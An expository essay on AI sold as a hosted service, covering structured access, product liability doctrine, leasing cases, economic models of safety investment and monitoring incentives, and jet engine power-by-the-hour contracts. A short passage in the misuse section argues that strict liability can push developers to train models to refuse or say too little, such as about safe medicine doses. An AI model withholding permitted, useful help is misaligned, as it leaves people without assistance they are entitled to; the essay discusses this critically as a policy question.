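# Selling AI as a Service the Developer Keeps Running: Effects on Liability and Safety Incentives

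## What it means to keep an AI system and sell its use

A company that develops an AI system can supply customers with a copy to run themselves, or it can keep the system on machines it controls and sell either access to it or just the work it does. The second arrangement is a retained service. Most people who use a chatbot are using a retained service. They type into a web page, and a model that stays in a data centre produces the answer. A passenger in a driverless taxi similarly pays for a trip in a car that somebody else owns, maintains and can call back to the depot.

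This arrangement can affect who pays when the system does harm. Courts have long tied a seller's responsibility to what the seller knows and can do, and a developer that still runs its product knows more and can do more than one that has shipped it. It may also have a stronger reason to fix faults after release, if it will keep paying for them. The same control has a drawback for everyone else, because one company can alter, monitor or switch off a system that thousands of others depend on.

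### From published weights to a taxi ride

A trained AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the software that runs it. Suppliers differ in how widely they distribute that file.

Some developers publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it and retrain it. The developer may keep the copyright and attach a licence, but it has no practical way to recall the copies. Other developers license a copy to a particular customer, which runs it on its own machines. A hospital might do this to keep patient records in the building. With a hosted model, the customer sends requests over the internet and never holds the weights. These requests often go through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program passes requests to another. A customer can also buy only the system's output. *Structured Access* (Shevlane,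 2022) describes an early case in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of the shapes of coronavirus proteins without building them an interface to the system.

| Form of supply | Who owns it | Who can change it | Who sees its use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The developer may keep the copyright; each user holds a copy | Anyone with a copy | The user | Each user, for that user's copy only |
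| Licensed copy on the customer's machines | The developer; the customer holds a licence | The developer, through new versions; the customer too, if it gets past the protections | The customer | The customer; the developer only weakly, through licence keys that expire |
| Hosted model | The developer | The developer; the customer only with tools the developer offers | The developer, and the customer for its own requests | The developer, for one customer or for all |
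| Finished result, such as a ride | The operator, often the developer itself | The operator | The operator | The operator; the customer can only cancel |

The licensed copy is the hardest of these arrangements to classify. A developer can issue keys that expire, encrypt the weights, or scramble the model so that retraining it fails. Shevlane called all this "an uphill struggle", because the software is on somebody else's computer and the developer cannot directly watch what happens there. A driverless car's connection may be unreliable, so the driving software has to be installed in the car, but a company that owns the whole fleet still controls the software. With hosted models, a second company often builds an application on the model and deals with the public. The developer can still monitor the application's requests and cut the application off.

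### Structured access: the safety case for hosting

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, coined the term "structured access" for hosting as a safety measure. Researchers at the time were debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and findings a laboratory should release. OpenAI had already tried a compromise in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, sharing the smaller versions first. It then gave approved users access to the next model, GPT-3, through an API and a web page. It did this partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people would use a freely available model to mass-produce disinformation.

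Shevlane built a general argument on that example. A model is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. Withholding some of the information is a poor way to separate good uses from bad ones, because users either know too little to run the model or know enough to do whatever they like with it. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot they feared would produce offensive text. They published the model without the final piece of code that generates text, so users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute online, which gave them full use of it. Information also spreads, and nobody can take it back once a danger is discovered. Lending the tool avoids these problems. The developer can set rules on who uses the model and for what, watch for breaches, shut out offenders and withdraw a capability that turns out to be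 harmful, and the customer has no copy to tamper with.

OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 show how closely a developer could manage what customers did with its system. OpenAI considered keyword extraction generally safe, prohibited spam, and reviewed uses involving social media posts case by case. It also discouraged outside developers from building open-ended chatbots. Before the end of 2022, it released one of its own, ChatGPT, to the general public. The particular restrictions proved temporary, but OpenAI kept the power to set and change them.

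Shevlane acknowledged the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and gave two replies. First, governments or independent bodies could decide who gets access to what. Second, giving everyone a copy of a technology lets them use it but gives them no say in how others use it. Shevlane compared this to making handcuffs widely available, which does not spread the power of arrest. The second reply is a fair point about what "democratizing" AI means. The first depends on someone creating those outside bodies, and in the GPT-3 case the developer wrote the rules itself. The chapter barely discusses legal liability.

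### Owning a thing and controlling it

Servitization, an older term from manufacturing, describes part of this arrangement. It is a manufacturer's shift from selling a product to selling its use or performance, as when an engine maker charges by the flying hour. The manufacturer usually keeps title to the product and operational control, which is the practical ability to change, monitor, restrict or stop it after customers have begun to use it.

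One party can own a product while another controls it. A bank that finances a fleet of leased lorries may own all of them but play no part in maintaining them. A seller can also keep control of a device that the customer has bought outright, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2013) gives two examples. In 2007 an Apple software update disabled iPhones that their owners had unlocked without permission. In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted unauthorized editions of some books, including George Orwell's *1984*, from customers' Kindles. American courts faced the question of whether legal responsibility should follow ownership, control or something else long before software, mostly in cases about trucks.

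### What an injured person has to prove

Under ordinary negligence law, a person who suffers harm must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a commercial seller pays for harm caused by a defective product even if the seller was careful. Sharkey (2024) traces how American law developed this rule in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. In the nineteenth century, an injured user could generally sue a seller only if the two had a contract. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a case about a car, ended that requirement, and courts adopted strict liability in the 1960s in response to mass production. Judges reasoned that manufacturers are better placed than customers to test for faults, can spread losses through prices or insurance, and hold the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove carelessness.

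"Defective" has three meanings. The standard statement is in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary by the American Law Institute that does not bind judges but that many of them follow. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, goes through it section by section, using the final draft:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care.
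- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have done the same.

Only liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict. Liability for design and warning defects depends on what was reasonable, which brings it close to negligence. Since one copy of a program rarely differs from the next, most complaints about software will probably concern its design or its warnings. Liability for these defects is still slightly stricter than negligence. As Smith points out, courts generally assume that a maker knew the risks of its product, so a jury may consider only whether the fix was worth its cost and ignore the cost of finding the flaw, which may be much larger.

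These rules apply to products. Section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, or something else distributed and used in a similar enough way. Services are excluded, even when a business sells them. This distinction protects people such as doctors and architects, who sell judgment and whom courts did not want to hold liable without fault. It is harder to apply when a deal includes both a product and a service. Steenson reports that the dye a hairdresser leaves on a customer's head is usually treated as sold, while the scissors are treated as part of the service. The status of software is unsettled. The American Law Institute records a decision in which the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that a piece of software was not a product under section 19. Sharkey would drop the old test for AI and use the scale of the possible harm to decide whether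 it is a product. American courts are now considering that question in suits over chatbots.

Software companies have also used contracts to limit their liability. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, they normally offer software "as is" and disclaim all liability in terms that users must accept. Those terms may bind users, but other people injured by the software never agreed to them.

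### The moment of sale, and what comes after

The traditional rule judges a product by its condition when it left the seller. That suited a world in which the seller then lost sight of it. The Restatement adds two duties that arise later, both narrow. Under section 10 a seller must give a warning after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would, and that depends on four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk of harm.
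2. It can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. It can reach them with a warning on which they can act.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden.

Section 11, on recalls, is narrower still. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acts unreasonably after a statute or regulation has specifically required the recall, or after it has begun one voluntarily. The drafters feared that a broader duty would oblige manufacturers to recall everything they had already sold whenever they improved safety. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati, Inc.* (1995), a case about an industrial press, the Supreme Court of Michigan likewise left recalls to legislatures and agencies, but noted that other courts had made exceptions where the manufacturer had assumed the duty or had a "controlling relationship" with the machine's owner.

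Leasing fits the moment-of-sale rule badly because the lessor keeps some control over the product. The classic case is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Cintrone v. Hertz Truck Leasing, Etc* (1965). Francisco Cintrone worked for a delivery firm that leased nine trucks from Hertz. The firm kept the trucks in its yard overnight, but drivers took them to the Hertz garage every evening for fuel and reported any faults on a slip. A Hertz mechanic inspected them every two weeks. On 3 April 1961, Cintrone was riding as a helper when the brakes failed and the 11-foot-high truck hit a railway bridge with a clearance of nine and a half feet. The jury found for Hertz, apparently because it thought nobody had been careless.

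The Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial. It held that a firm in the business of renting vehicles promises that they will be fit for the road throughout the rental. If defective brakes caused the crash, Hertz was liable however careful it had been. The judges gave the same reasons that support strict liability for manufacturers: the lessor is better able to know and control the vehicle's condition and to spread the loss.

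The judges disagreed about the role of control. For the majority, the promise arose from renting out the truck, with or without a maintenance agreement. Hertz's "retained supervision and control" mattered because it let the company keep that promise by repairing a truck or taking it off the road. Justice Proctor, concurring, treated control as central. Because Hertz got each truck back every evening, Proctor wrote, it was as if the company leased it again each day. In Proctor's view, a lessor that hands over a vehicle for a year and leaves the upkeep to the customer should be liable only for defects present at the start. An AI developer that hosts its model resembles Hertz on either view, while one that licenses a copy for the customer to maintain resembles Hertz only on the majority's.

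Other courts followed. The Supreme Court of California extended strict liability to lessors, and a Delaware decision published on Leagle let an injured bystander sue Ryder, another truck-rental company, under the same rule. Section 20 of the Restatement made strict liability for lessors the standard position by covering anyone who "sells or otherwise distributes" a product commercially, including lessors.

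Congress took the opposite approach to a related question. Some states had made vehicle owners, including rental firms, liable for the negligence of whoever was driving. The Graves Amendment of August 2005, codified as *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*, ended this vicarious liability for rental firms. A firm in the business of renting or leasing vehicles is no longer liable "by reason of being the owner" for harm that arises while a customer has the vehicle, provided that the firm itself was not negligent and did nothing criminal.

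Together, the two rules suggest that ownership alone counts for little. Hertz had to answer for the truck's brakes because it supplied the truck and was best placed to maintain it, whereas a rental firm does not have to answer for a customer's driving, which it does not control. However, the Act does not mention defective vehicles, and its protection depends on the lessor not being negligent, while a strict liability claim does not require proof of negligence. A lessor could therefore try to use the Act against a claim like Cintrone's. The Act's wording better supports the reading that such a claim rests on supplying a faulty vehicle, not on owning it.

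### Smith's argument: the more a seller can do, the more it may owe

If control matters this much in leasing, it should also matter for any product that stays connected to its maker. Smith worked out the consequences in the 2013 draft, which the *Georgetown Law Journal* published in 2014 as *Proximity-Driven Liability*. Smith uses "proximity" to mean a seller's information about, access to and control over its products, their users and their uses.

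Judges weigh the risk, the burden of guarding against it and the public interest when they decide whether a duty exists. Juries do something similar when they decide whether a defendant fell short. Anything that makes precautions less burdensome therefore favors the injured person in both decisions, and proximity to the system has that effect.

The more a seller knows, the more it can foresee. A drone maker that knows from location data that one of its drones regularly flies over a school will struggle to call an accident there unforeseeable. Smith also imagines three parents buying soup for children with coeliac disease. The first simply takes a can off a supermarket shelf, the second asks the manager for something gluten-free, and the third types "gluten-free soup" into an online shop and buys the top result. All three cans contain gluten. Under existing warranty law, a seller that knows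 the buyer's particular purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on its judgment promises that the goods will suit that purpose. The first parent therefore has no claim of this kind, and the second may have one. The third parent's claim gets stronger the more the shop has learned from earlier purchases.

A maker's continuing access to its products weakens the limits on its duty to warn. Each of the four conditions in section 10 is based on the assumption that it is hard to learn about dangers and reach users. Little of this is still hard for a maker that monitors its products in use and can display a message on their screens.

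Control can also make a developer liable for failing to repair flaws, in two ways. If each update or renewed subscription counts as a new sale, a court would judge the product as of that later date, and a flaw the developer had left uncorrected would be an ordinary design defect. Alternatively, courts might recognize a duty to update. They had nearly always refused to, but Smith noticed that the three leading exceptions all came from aviation, where manufacturers advise airlines about maintenance and overhaul for years after a sale. One critic of the duty had concluded from the cases that it could arise only if the danger was extraordinary and the maker could locate the owners and regain control of the product. The maker of a connected product can meet the last two conditions remotely.

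The developer's control also extends to how customers use the system. Negligent entrustment is liability for supplying a thing to someone the supplier knows is likely to cause harm with it, and it depends on the supplier's continuing power to permit or forbid the use. A developer gives up that power if it sells the system outright but keeps it if it sells a subscription.

Smith presented this as a forecast, with "could" in nearly every claim. Courts might continue to leave recalls to regulators. A duty to update might discourage manufacturers from making products they can update, although Smith thought that selling a product that can't be updated might one day count as a defect in itself. The European Union has since included a manufacturer's continuing control in its product liability directive, so part of the idea no longer depends on judges there.

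Smith was also cautious about concluding that more duty would mean more liability, because other things will change too. Products may get safer, lawsuits may become harder to bring, and business models may change. Smith worried more about uncertainty. When nobody can say how a new product will behave or how a court will treat it, the risk is hard to price and insure, and a company may hold back something safer than what people use now or sell something it should not. Smith did not conclude that lawmakers should just provide certainty, since certainty for one party can hurt another. For example, in 1994 Congress cut off certain claims against makers of small aircraft after 18 years, which helped the makers but left some injured people with no one to sue.

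Companies can respond to the uncertainty by keeping more control over their products. The market for small aircraft shows why they might want to. By the mid-1980s fewer than a thousand were sold each year, and their price had to cover claims arising from tens of thousands built since the 1940s and still flying. A maker that leases its products can retire old units, as General Motors did with its first modern electric car, taking many back from drivers in California and crushing them. A maker that sells subscriptions can restrict a feature when data suggest a problem, and can pay this year's claims out of this year's fees. Liability may therefore push firms toward control, which then brings more liability, a loop that Smith called a spiral. Smith's companion essay, *Planning for the Obsolescence of Technologies Not Yet Invented*, went beyond prediction and recommended such control, on the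 ground that a maker able to "virtually recall" a product can deal with its risks a year or two at a time.

Finally, a manufacturer can stop selling the product and provide the service itself. Running the service gives the company the most control it can have and so, by Smith's reasoning, the widest duties of care. But it may also exempt the company from strict product liability, which applies only to products. Smith thought this a poor basis for a business strategy, since a product is probably still sold somewhere in the supply chain. Such a sale is harder to find when a company trains its own model, runs it in its own data centre and sells only answers.

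## When control gives a developer reason to take care

A developer that keeps running its system can keep reducing the risk of harm for as long as it has customers. How much it will spend on this depends largely on how much of the harm it expects to pay for, as a simple model shows.

### Two kinds of care

Suppose a developer can spend money on care at two points. Before release it can test the system and train it further, at a cost of *x*. After release it can monitor, restrict and repair the system, at a cost of *y*. Both reduce *p*, the chance of a harm of size *H*. Society does best when the sum of both costs and the expected harm is as low as possible:

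*x* + *y* + *pH*

The developer tries to minimize a different sum:

*x* + *y* + *p*(*sH* + *B*)

*s* is the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for, allowing for victims who never sue and cases it wins. *B* is the business it would lose after a failure. If *sH* + *B* is smaller than *H*, the developer has too little reason to take care at either point. Under the time-of-sale rule, *s* is close to zero for a seller when only later care could have prevented the harm. A provider that keeps operational control can still take that care, and its *s* will be larger if Smith is right about how the law will develop.

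An invented example puts numbers on this. Monitoring costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $5 million a year to $1 million, so society saves $4 million for an outlay of $2 million. The developer's own saving depends on its stake:

| Developer's position | Yearly saving from monitoring | Does it pay $2 million to monitor? |
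|---|---|---|
| Seller that bears none of the later loss | $0 | No |
| Provider that bears 60% | $2.4 million | Yes |
| Provider that bears 30% | $1.2 million | No |
| Provider that bears 30% and loses $25 million of business per failure | $2.2 million | Yes |

The developer breaks even when it would lose $50 million from a failure, because cutting the chance of that loss by four percentage points is worth $2 million. The calculation is the same whether the loss comes through the courts or from customers. An engine maker paid by the flying hour, for instance, loses income whenever an engine stops, regardless of who is legally to blame.

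The prospect of losing customers may give a developer more reason to take care than the prospect of paying damages. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites empirical research in which the reputational harm from a lawsuit deterred companies more than the money they had to pay. Reputational harm deters a developer only if customers hear about the failure and can switch to another provider.

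Control can also reduce care before release. In the same example, suppose a test costs $1.2 million a year and halves whatever chance of harm remains. Without monitoring, the test is worth running because it reduces expected harm by $2.5 million. Once monitoring has brought the chance down to 1%, the test reduces expected harm by only $500,000, less than it costs, so skipping it is the right decision. A hosted model might therefore get less testing than a shipped one and still be safer, but only if monitoring catches faults in time. If a fault does all its damage in the first hour, a developer that planned to fix faults later will have skipped the only precaution that could have helped.

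### Passing the cost on to customers

The example holds the price of the service fixed. In practice, a provider that expects to pay more for accidents will try to charge more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out the consequences for a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. First, the provider chooses how much to invest in safety. Each business then bargains with the provider over the access fee and decides whether to add its own safety training. Finally, the businesses compete for customers. In the main version of Tsoy's model, only the businesses pay for accidents.

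The provider still has a reason to invest, because a safer model is worth more to its customers and it can charge for that. But it has spent the money before the bargaining starts, and its customers keep part of the gain. Suppose in the invented example that customers bear 60% of the harm, know whether the provider monitors, and split any gain with it evenly. Monitoring saves them $2.4 million. The provider gets $1.2 million of that in higher fees, which does not cover the $2 million cost. This is why Tsoy finds that a provider may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. (The businesses do the opposite with their own safety training. Competition pushes them to spend more than would maximize the industry's profit.)

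Tsoy finds that shifting existing liability from the businesses to the provider changes the fee, but not safety investment or anyone's profit. This result comes from an extension that covers fees charged per token, the small unit of text by which providers bill. The provider charges more to cover what it expects to pay, and customers bargain some of that back if the model is safer. In the invented example, the provider would again keep only half of the $2.4 million. The earlier result, in which a provider bearing 60% chose to monitor, therefore depends on the provider keeping the whole saving.

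New liability, for harm that neither the provider nor the businesses paid for before, does change investment, and it pushes in two directions. In Tsoy's equations, investment rises and falls with the product

(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*)(*b* + *b*ₚ)

The first bracket is roughly the margin left after the costs of running the model (*w*), other production and existing unavoidable accidents (*a*), and new liability that training cannot reduce (*a*ₚ). The second is the cost of accidents that more safety training can prevent, including *b*ₚ, the part newly placed on the provider. If a new rule doubles the preventable costs and takes a tenth off the margin, the product of the brackets rises by 80%. If it adds a tenth to the preventable costs and takes a fifth off the margin, the product falls by 12%, leaving less money for safety than before. A law's effect on safety spending therefore depends a good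 deal on whether it charges developers for accidents they know how to prevent.

Tsoy leaves catastrophic risk out of the model. The provider makes its only safety decision at the start, so the results apply more directly to training and testing than to daily monitoring. The results depend most on the assumption that businesses know how safe the AI model is when they bargain over the fee.

### When customers cannot see the care

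Buyers of AI seldom know how a developer collected its data or tested its system. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models what happens when buyers lack this information. An expert, such as a physician, chooses between a safe course and a risky one that may harm a client. The expert can buy advice from an AI system and can pay to check whether it rests on a hallucination, a plausible but false output. The developer can spend money on accuracy, but buyers cannot observe how much. Either the expert or the developer pays for any harm. The paper calls the expert the AI's "operator", meaning the professional who uses it, not the company that hosts it.

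If the expert is liable, they check the advice as much as is best for society, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy because buyers will not pay for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it does invest in accuracy, but the expert may follow doubtful advice because somebody else will pay for the mistake. A chart in an earlier version of the paper (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) assumes that the risky course goes wrong 30% of the time and then does harm worth five times the expert's gain. With those values, the paper's formulas imply that a liable expert checks favorable advice whenever the AI's chance of being reliable is between about 14% and 89%, while the expert never checks if the developer is liable.

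Which rule is better depends on how accurate the technology already is. Making the expert liable can be better only where it leads to checking that is worth the effort. Once systems are accurate enough that checking adds little, De Chiara and colleagues find that developer liability does better, because it still gives the developer a reason to improve accuracy. The 2025 version adds that if buyers could observe accuracy, making the expert liable would lead the developer to invest efficiently too, which helps to reconcile this model with Tsoy's. The choice of who is liable therefore matters most when customers cannot judge the developer's care for themselves.

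Developers can have a reason to accept liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if they were sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage customers to adopt the system and can also commit the company to investing more in avoiding infringement.

In *Product liability for defective AI* (2024), the legal scholar Miriam Buiten similarly proposes that the standard for a defect should depend on how much control producers and users have over a risk, relative to each other, and how well each understands it. Autonomous systems change the usual balance because users do less and often cannot judge the danger, while producers cannot foresee everything the system will do. In a 2023 draft, Buiten noted that courts would have to settle on an acceptable failure rate and decide how much monitoring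 to expect of users. A producer that hosts its system keeps some of the control it would otherwise lose at the sale. By Buiten's reasoning, this favors holding the producer to a stricter standard, at least for faults that show up in its records but not in the customer's.

### The incentive not to look

Those records can also count against the provider. Monitoring produces logs, and an injured person's lawyer can demand them. Suppose, in the invented example, that after a failure the provider has a 30% chance of having to pay if it keeps no logs and a 60% chance if it does. Leaving lost business aside, its yearly costs are:

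- without monitoring, 5% × 30% × $100 million = $1.5 million;
- with monitoring, $2 million + 1% × 60% × $100 million = $2.6 million.

The provider chooses not to monitor, which costs society $2 million a year more than monitoring would. Earlier, losing $25 million of business per failure was enough to make the provider monitor, but now the loss would have to exceed $27.5 million. But if the chance of having to pay is 60% with or without logs, not monitoring costs the provider $3 million, so it monitors.

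Ramakrishnan gives two reasons why strict liability would, at best, only partly bring about that second case. Logs help a victim prove negligence because they may reveal what the developer knew and failed to do, and under strict liability that knowledge should not matter. But evidence that a company knew of a danger still exposes it to punitive damages, which courts add as a punishment, and makes juries more generous about pain and suffering. The victim also still has to prove that this particular system caused the harm, and logs may be the only way to do so. If a criminal uses a hosted model in a cyberattack, the provider's logs can connect the two, whereas victims of an attack with a downloaded copy may never find out which model it was. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers an advantage under both rules if they choose the riskier form of release. Under negligence, the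 developer at least has to consider that a jury may find the release itself careless.

A negligence rule can even encourage a provider to monitor, if courts treat failing to monitor as careless. Suppose a provider that doesn't monitor then has a 60% chance of having to pay, and one that monitors properly has a 10% chance. The yearly costs become $3 million without monitoring and $2.1 million with it, so monitoring saves $900,000, more than it did under strict liability. The incentive to monitor therefore depends heavily on whether courts ask what the provider knew or what it should have found out.

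Ramakrishnan proposes that when an AI system behaves in a clearly flawed way, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer negligence without further evidence about the developer's precautions. In the first version of the example, this would raise the 30% chance faced by a provider with no logs, and monitoring becomes cheaper once that chance passes 52%. Legislatures could also add extra damages when a developer has failed to investigate harms. If the chance stayed at 30%, about $74 million on top of the ordinary $100 million would be enough to make monitoring cheaper. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such adjustment can fully remove the incentive not to monitor, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision.

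### When the developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster and could not pay more than that, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it may escape liability by being careful, which gives it a reason to choose the safer one.

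Another of Ramakrishnan's examples includes enough figures to check the extent of this advantage. A developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose one of three safety regimes. The totals below, in millions of dollars, are calculated from these figures. The last column assumes that a court would treat the advanced regime as reasonable care.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Developer's total under strict liability | Developer's total under negligence |
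|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the developer adopts the basic one under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger regimes, but by these numbers that is true only of the advanced one. Even with no precautions, the developer's expected loss is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, so the threat of damages against the company cannot make it worth buying, whatever standard the court sets.

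A developer facing bankruptcy over harm it has already caused may gamble on riskier projects, hoping to earn enough to survive the judgment. This is a particular worry with a retained service, because the developer may still be running the system while the case is in court.

Insurance is one response. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes following the example of nuclear power by making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance. The law would cap their liability, but well above what they could pay themselves. Trout considers the cap necessary to keep premiums affordable. The developer would pay a definite premium before any disaster, and the insurer would have its own reasons to inspect the system and press for precautions. Hosting should make those inspections easier, because the insurer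 has only one system to examine and the developer holds its records.

### Misuse and the amount of use

The discussion so far has assumed that taking more care only costs money. But the easiest way for a provider to prevent harm is often to refuse requests or withdraw a feature, which also takes something useful away from users. Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, although the same teaching is valuable to everyone else.

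In another invented example, a feature is worth $10 million a year to society and causes $4 million of expected harm, for a net gain of $6 million. The developer collects only $3 million of the feature's value. Under strict liability it pays for all the harm, loses $1 million and withdraws the feature. Under negligence it can keep the feature if the court accepts that offering it was reasonable. Defenders of strict liability answer that governments can subsidize activities with wide benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change the decision about a particular request. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses advice about safe doses of a medicine will still train its model to say too little, however large the subsidy.

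Strict liability has an advantage over negligence when the harm depends on how much a system runs. In the first example, monitoring still leaves a 1% chance of harm, an expected loss of $1 million a year. If the provider doubles its customers and the risk doubles too, society's expected loss rises by another $1 million a year. A provider under strict liability takes that increase into account. Under negligence, it pays nothing as long as it monitors properly. Courts treat truck drivers similarly, considering how carefully a driver drove but not whether the driver should have taken a shorter road.

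Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favors strict liability for advanced AI, argues that a negligence claim fails when nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behavior, because there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent; developers instead say they took reasonable precautions.

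Ramakrishnan's answer is stronger for a hosted model than for one the developer has sold, because a seller decides on release only once, while a provider decides every day to keep the system running, with more evidence each time. Justice Proctor similarly thought that Hertz leased its truck again each day. The answer is weaker on scale. A court may well fault a provider for keeping a dangerous model in service, but it is unlikely to tell a careful provider to have fewer customers.

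### What control cannot supply

Operational control lets the provider take care after release, often cheaply, but does not give it a reason to spend the money. To have that reason, the provider must expect failures to cost it more, in damages or lost customers, than care would, and it must keep enough of the saving when it negotiates its fees. Looking for faults must not raise its legal costs by more than finding faults lowers them. The provider also needs assets or insurance comparable to the possible harm, and customers who keep checking the output where their checks still catch mistakes.

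Developers that keep running their AI as a service are therefore likely to be best at handling faults that recur, that customers notice, and that cost less than the company is worth. They are likely to handle harm to strangers less well when the victims can't trace it back to the system, since those victims can't take their business elsewhere or prove their case in court. If a disaster would cost more than the developer's assets, the developer's control over the system helps only if someone other than its creditors and victims, such as a regulator or an insurer, can make the developer use it.

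## Jet engines paid for by the flying hour

Jet engines should suit a supplier that stays responsible for them after the sale, because most of their faults are obvious to customers and affordable to repair. Manufacturers have also sold engine maintenance in two ways for decades, so researchers can compare how reliable engines are under each.

### How the contracts work

Under a traditional time-and-materials contract, the airline pays for labour and parts each time an engine comes into the workshop. The law firm briefing *A Practical Guide to Aircraft Engine RPFH Agreements* (Morgan Lewis, 2024) explains that this is a problem if the manufacturer also does the repairs, because it then earns more when its engines are unreliable and its parts are expensive.

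A performance-based contract pays the supplier for working time or output, not for repairs and parts. Rolls-Royce (2012) says it invented the version for engines in 1962, when it offered owners of a small business jet "Power-by-the-Hour", a replacement service for the Viper engine at a fixed cost per flying hour. Its current contract for airlines is TotalCare. According to Rolls-Royce's *TotalCare* page, the airline pays a fixed dollar rate per hour flown, while Rolls-Royce monitors the engine, plans its maintenance and takes on the risk of expensive repairs.

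An invented example shows how charging by the flying hour changes the manufacturer's interests. The manufacturer earns $250 per flying hour from an engine that flies 4,000 hours a year, or $20 million over 20 years. Each workshop visit costs the manufacturer $4 million, and under a time-and-materials contract it would bill the airline $5 million for the visit. Better maintenance would extend the time between visits from four years to five, so the engine would need four visits over the 20 years instead of five.

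| Contract | Profit with five visits | Profit with four visits |
|---|---|---|
| Time and materials | $5 million | $4 million |
| Hourly | $0 | $4 million |

The improvement costs the manufacturer $1 million in profit under the first contract and earns it $4 million under the second. An hourly contract also gives the manufacturer a reason to finish repairs quickly, because it earns nothing while the engine is in the workshop.

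Airlines like the predictable bills. Engines delivered together tend to need overhauls together, so an airline without such a contract can face several large bills in one year. The contracts are especially attractive for new engine types, whose reliability nobody yet knows and which usually only the manufacturer can repair. Morgan Lewis reports that every airline customer for certain engine types has signed up.

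The manufacturer's incentives also depend on the length of the contract. TotalCare Life covers an engine for as long as the airline operates it and can pass to the next operator. TotalCare Term has a lower rate, lasts for a fixed period and pays for only the workshop visits expected in that period. Under the shorter contract, a manufacturer has less reason to do work whose benefits will come only after the contract ends.

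### Who owns the engines

Rolls-Royce sells its engines, although popular accounts often say that it keeps them and rents out their thrust. Huxley's *Non-trivial solution*, for example, says the company "doesn't sell a single one". Airlines have traditionally bought engines as part of the aircraft, and leasing companies own a significant share of the world's fleet. Rolls-Royce's *2019 Full Year Results* (2020) report that it delivered 510 engines for widebody airliners that year, at an average loss of £1.2 million each. The company makes its money afterwards, from services, which brought in £7.2 billion in 2025, compared with £3.2 billion from original equipment, according to FlightGlobal. Rolls-Royce does keep a pool of spare engines to lease out, which may be one source of the confusion.

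Under an hourly contract, the manufacturer usually gives up title to the engine but keeps control of its maintenance, while the airline operates it. An AI developer that hosts its model keeps much more, because it both owns and runs the model.

Even this limited control can inconvenience the engine's owner. Leasing companies told Airfinance Journal's *Engines Guide 2015* that TotalCare left them with less say over maintenance because Rolls-Royce collected the money for it directly from the airline. One aircraft appraiser said the value of the Trent 500, an engine with few buyers, "is what Rolls-Royce will pay for it".

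### Do hourly contracts make engines more reliable?

The best evidence comes from Rolls-Royce's own records. Guajardo, Cohen, Netessine and colleagues (2012) compared engines under the two kinds of contract in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*. *Management Science* published the paper, but the free version is a July 2009 draft with different estimates. The details of the data and method below come from the draft.

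The draft covers July 2002 to July 2007. The researchers dropped four of the nine engine models in the records because those models had only hourly contracts. That left 763 engines of five models, belonging to 62 customers, and hourly contracts covered 79% of these engines. They measured reliability as the average number of flying hours between removals, when mechanics take an engine off the aircraft for repair or maintenance. Two-thirds of the engines were removed only once in the five years, and the sample excluded engines that were never removed. The records didn't include removals before July 2002, so the researchers estimated how many hours each engine had flown by then and counted from that point.

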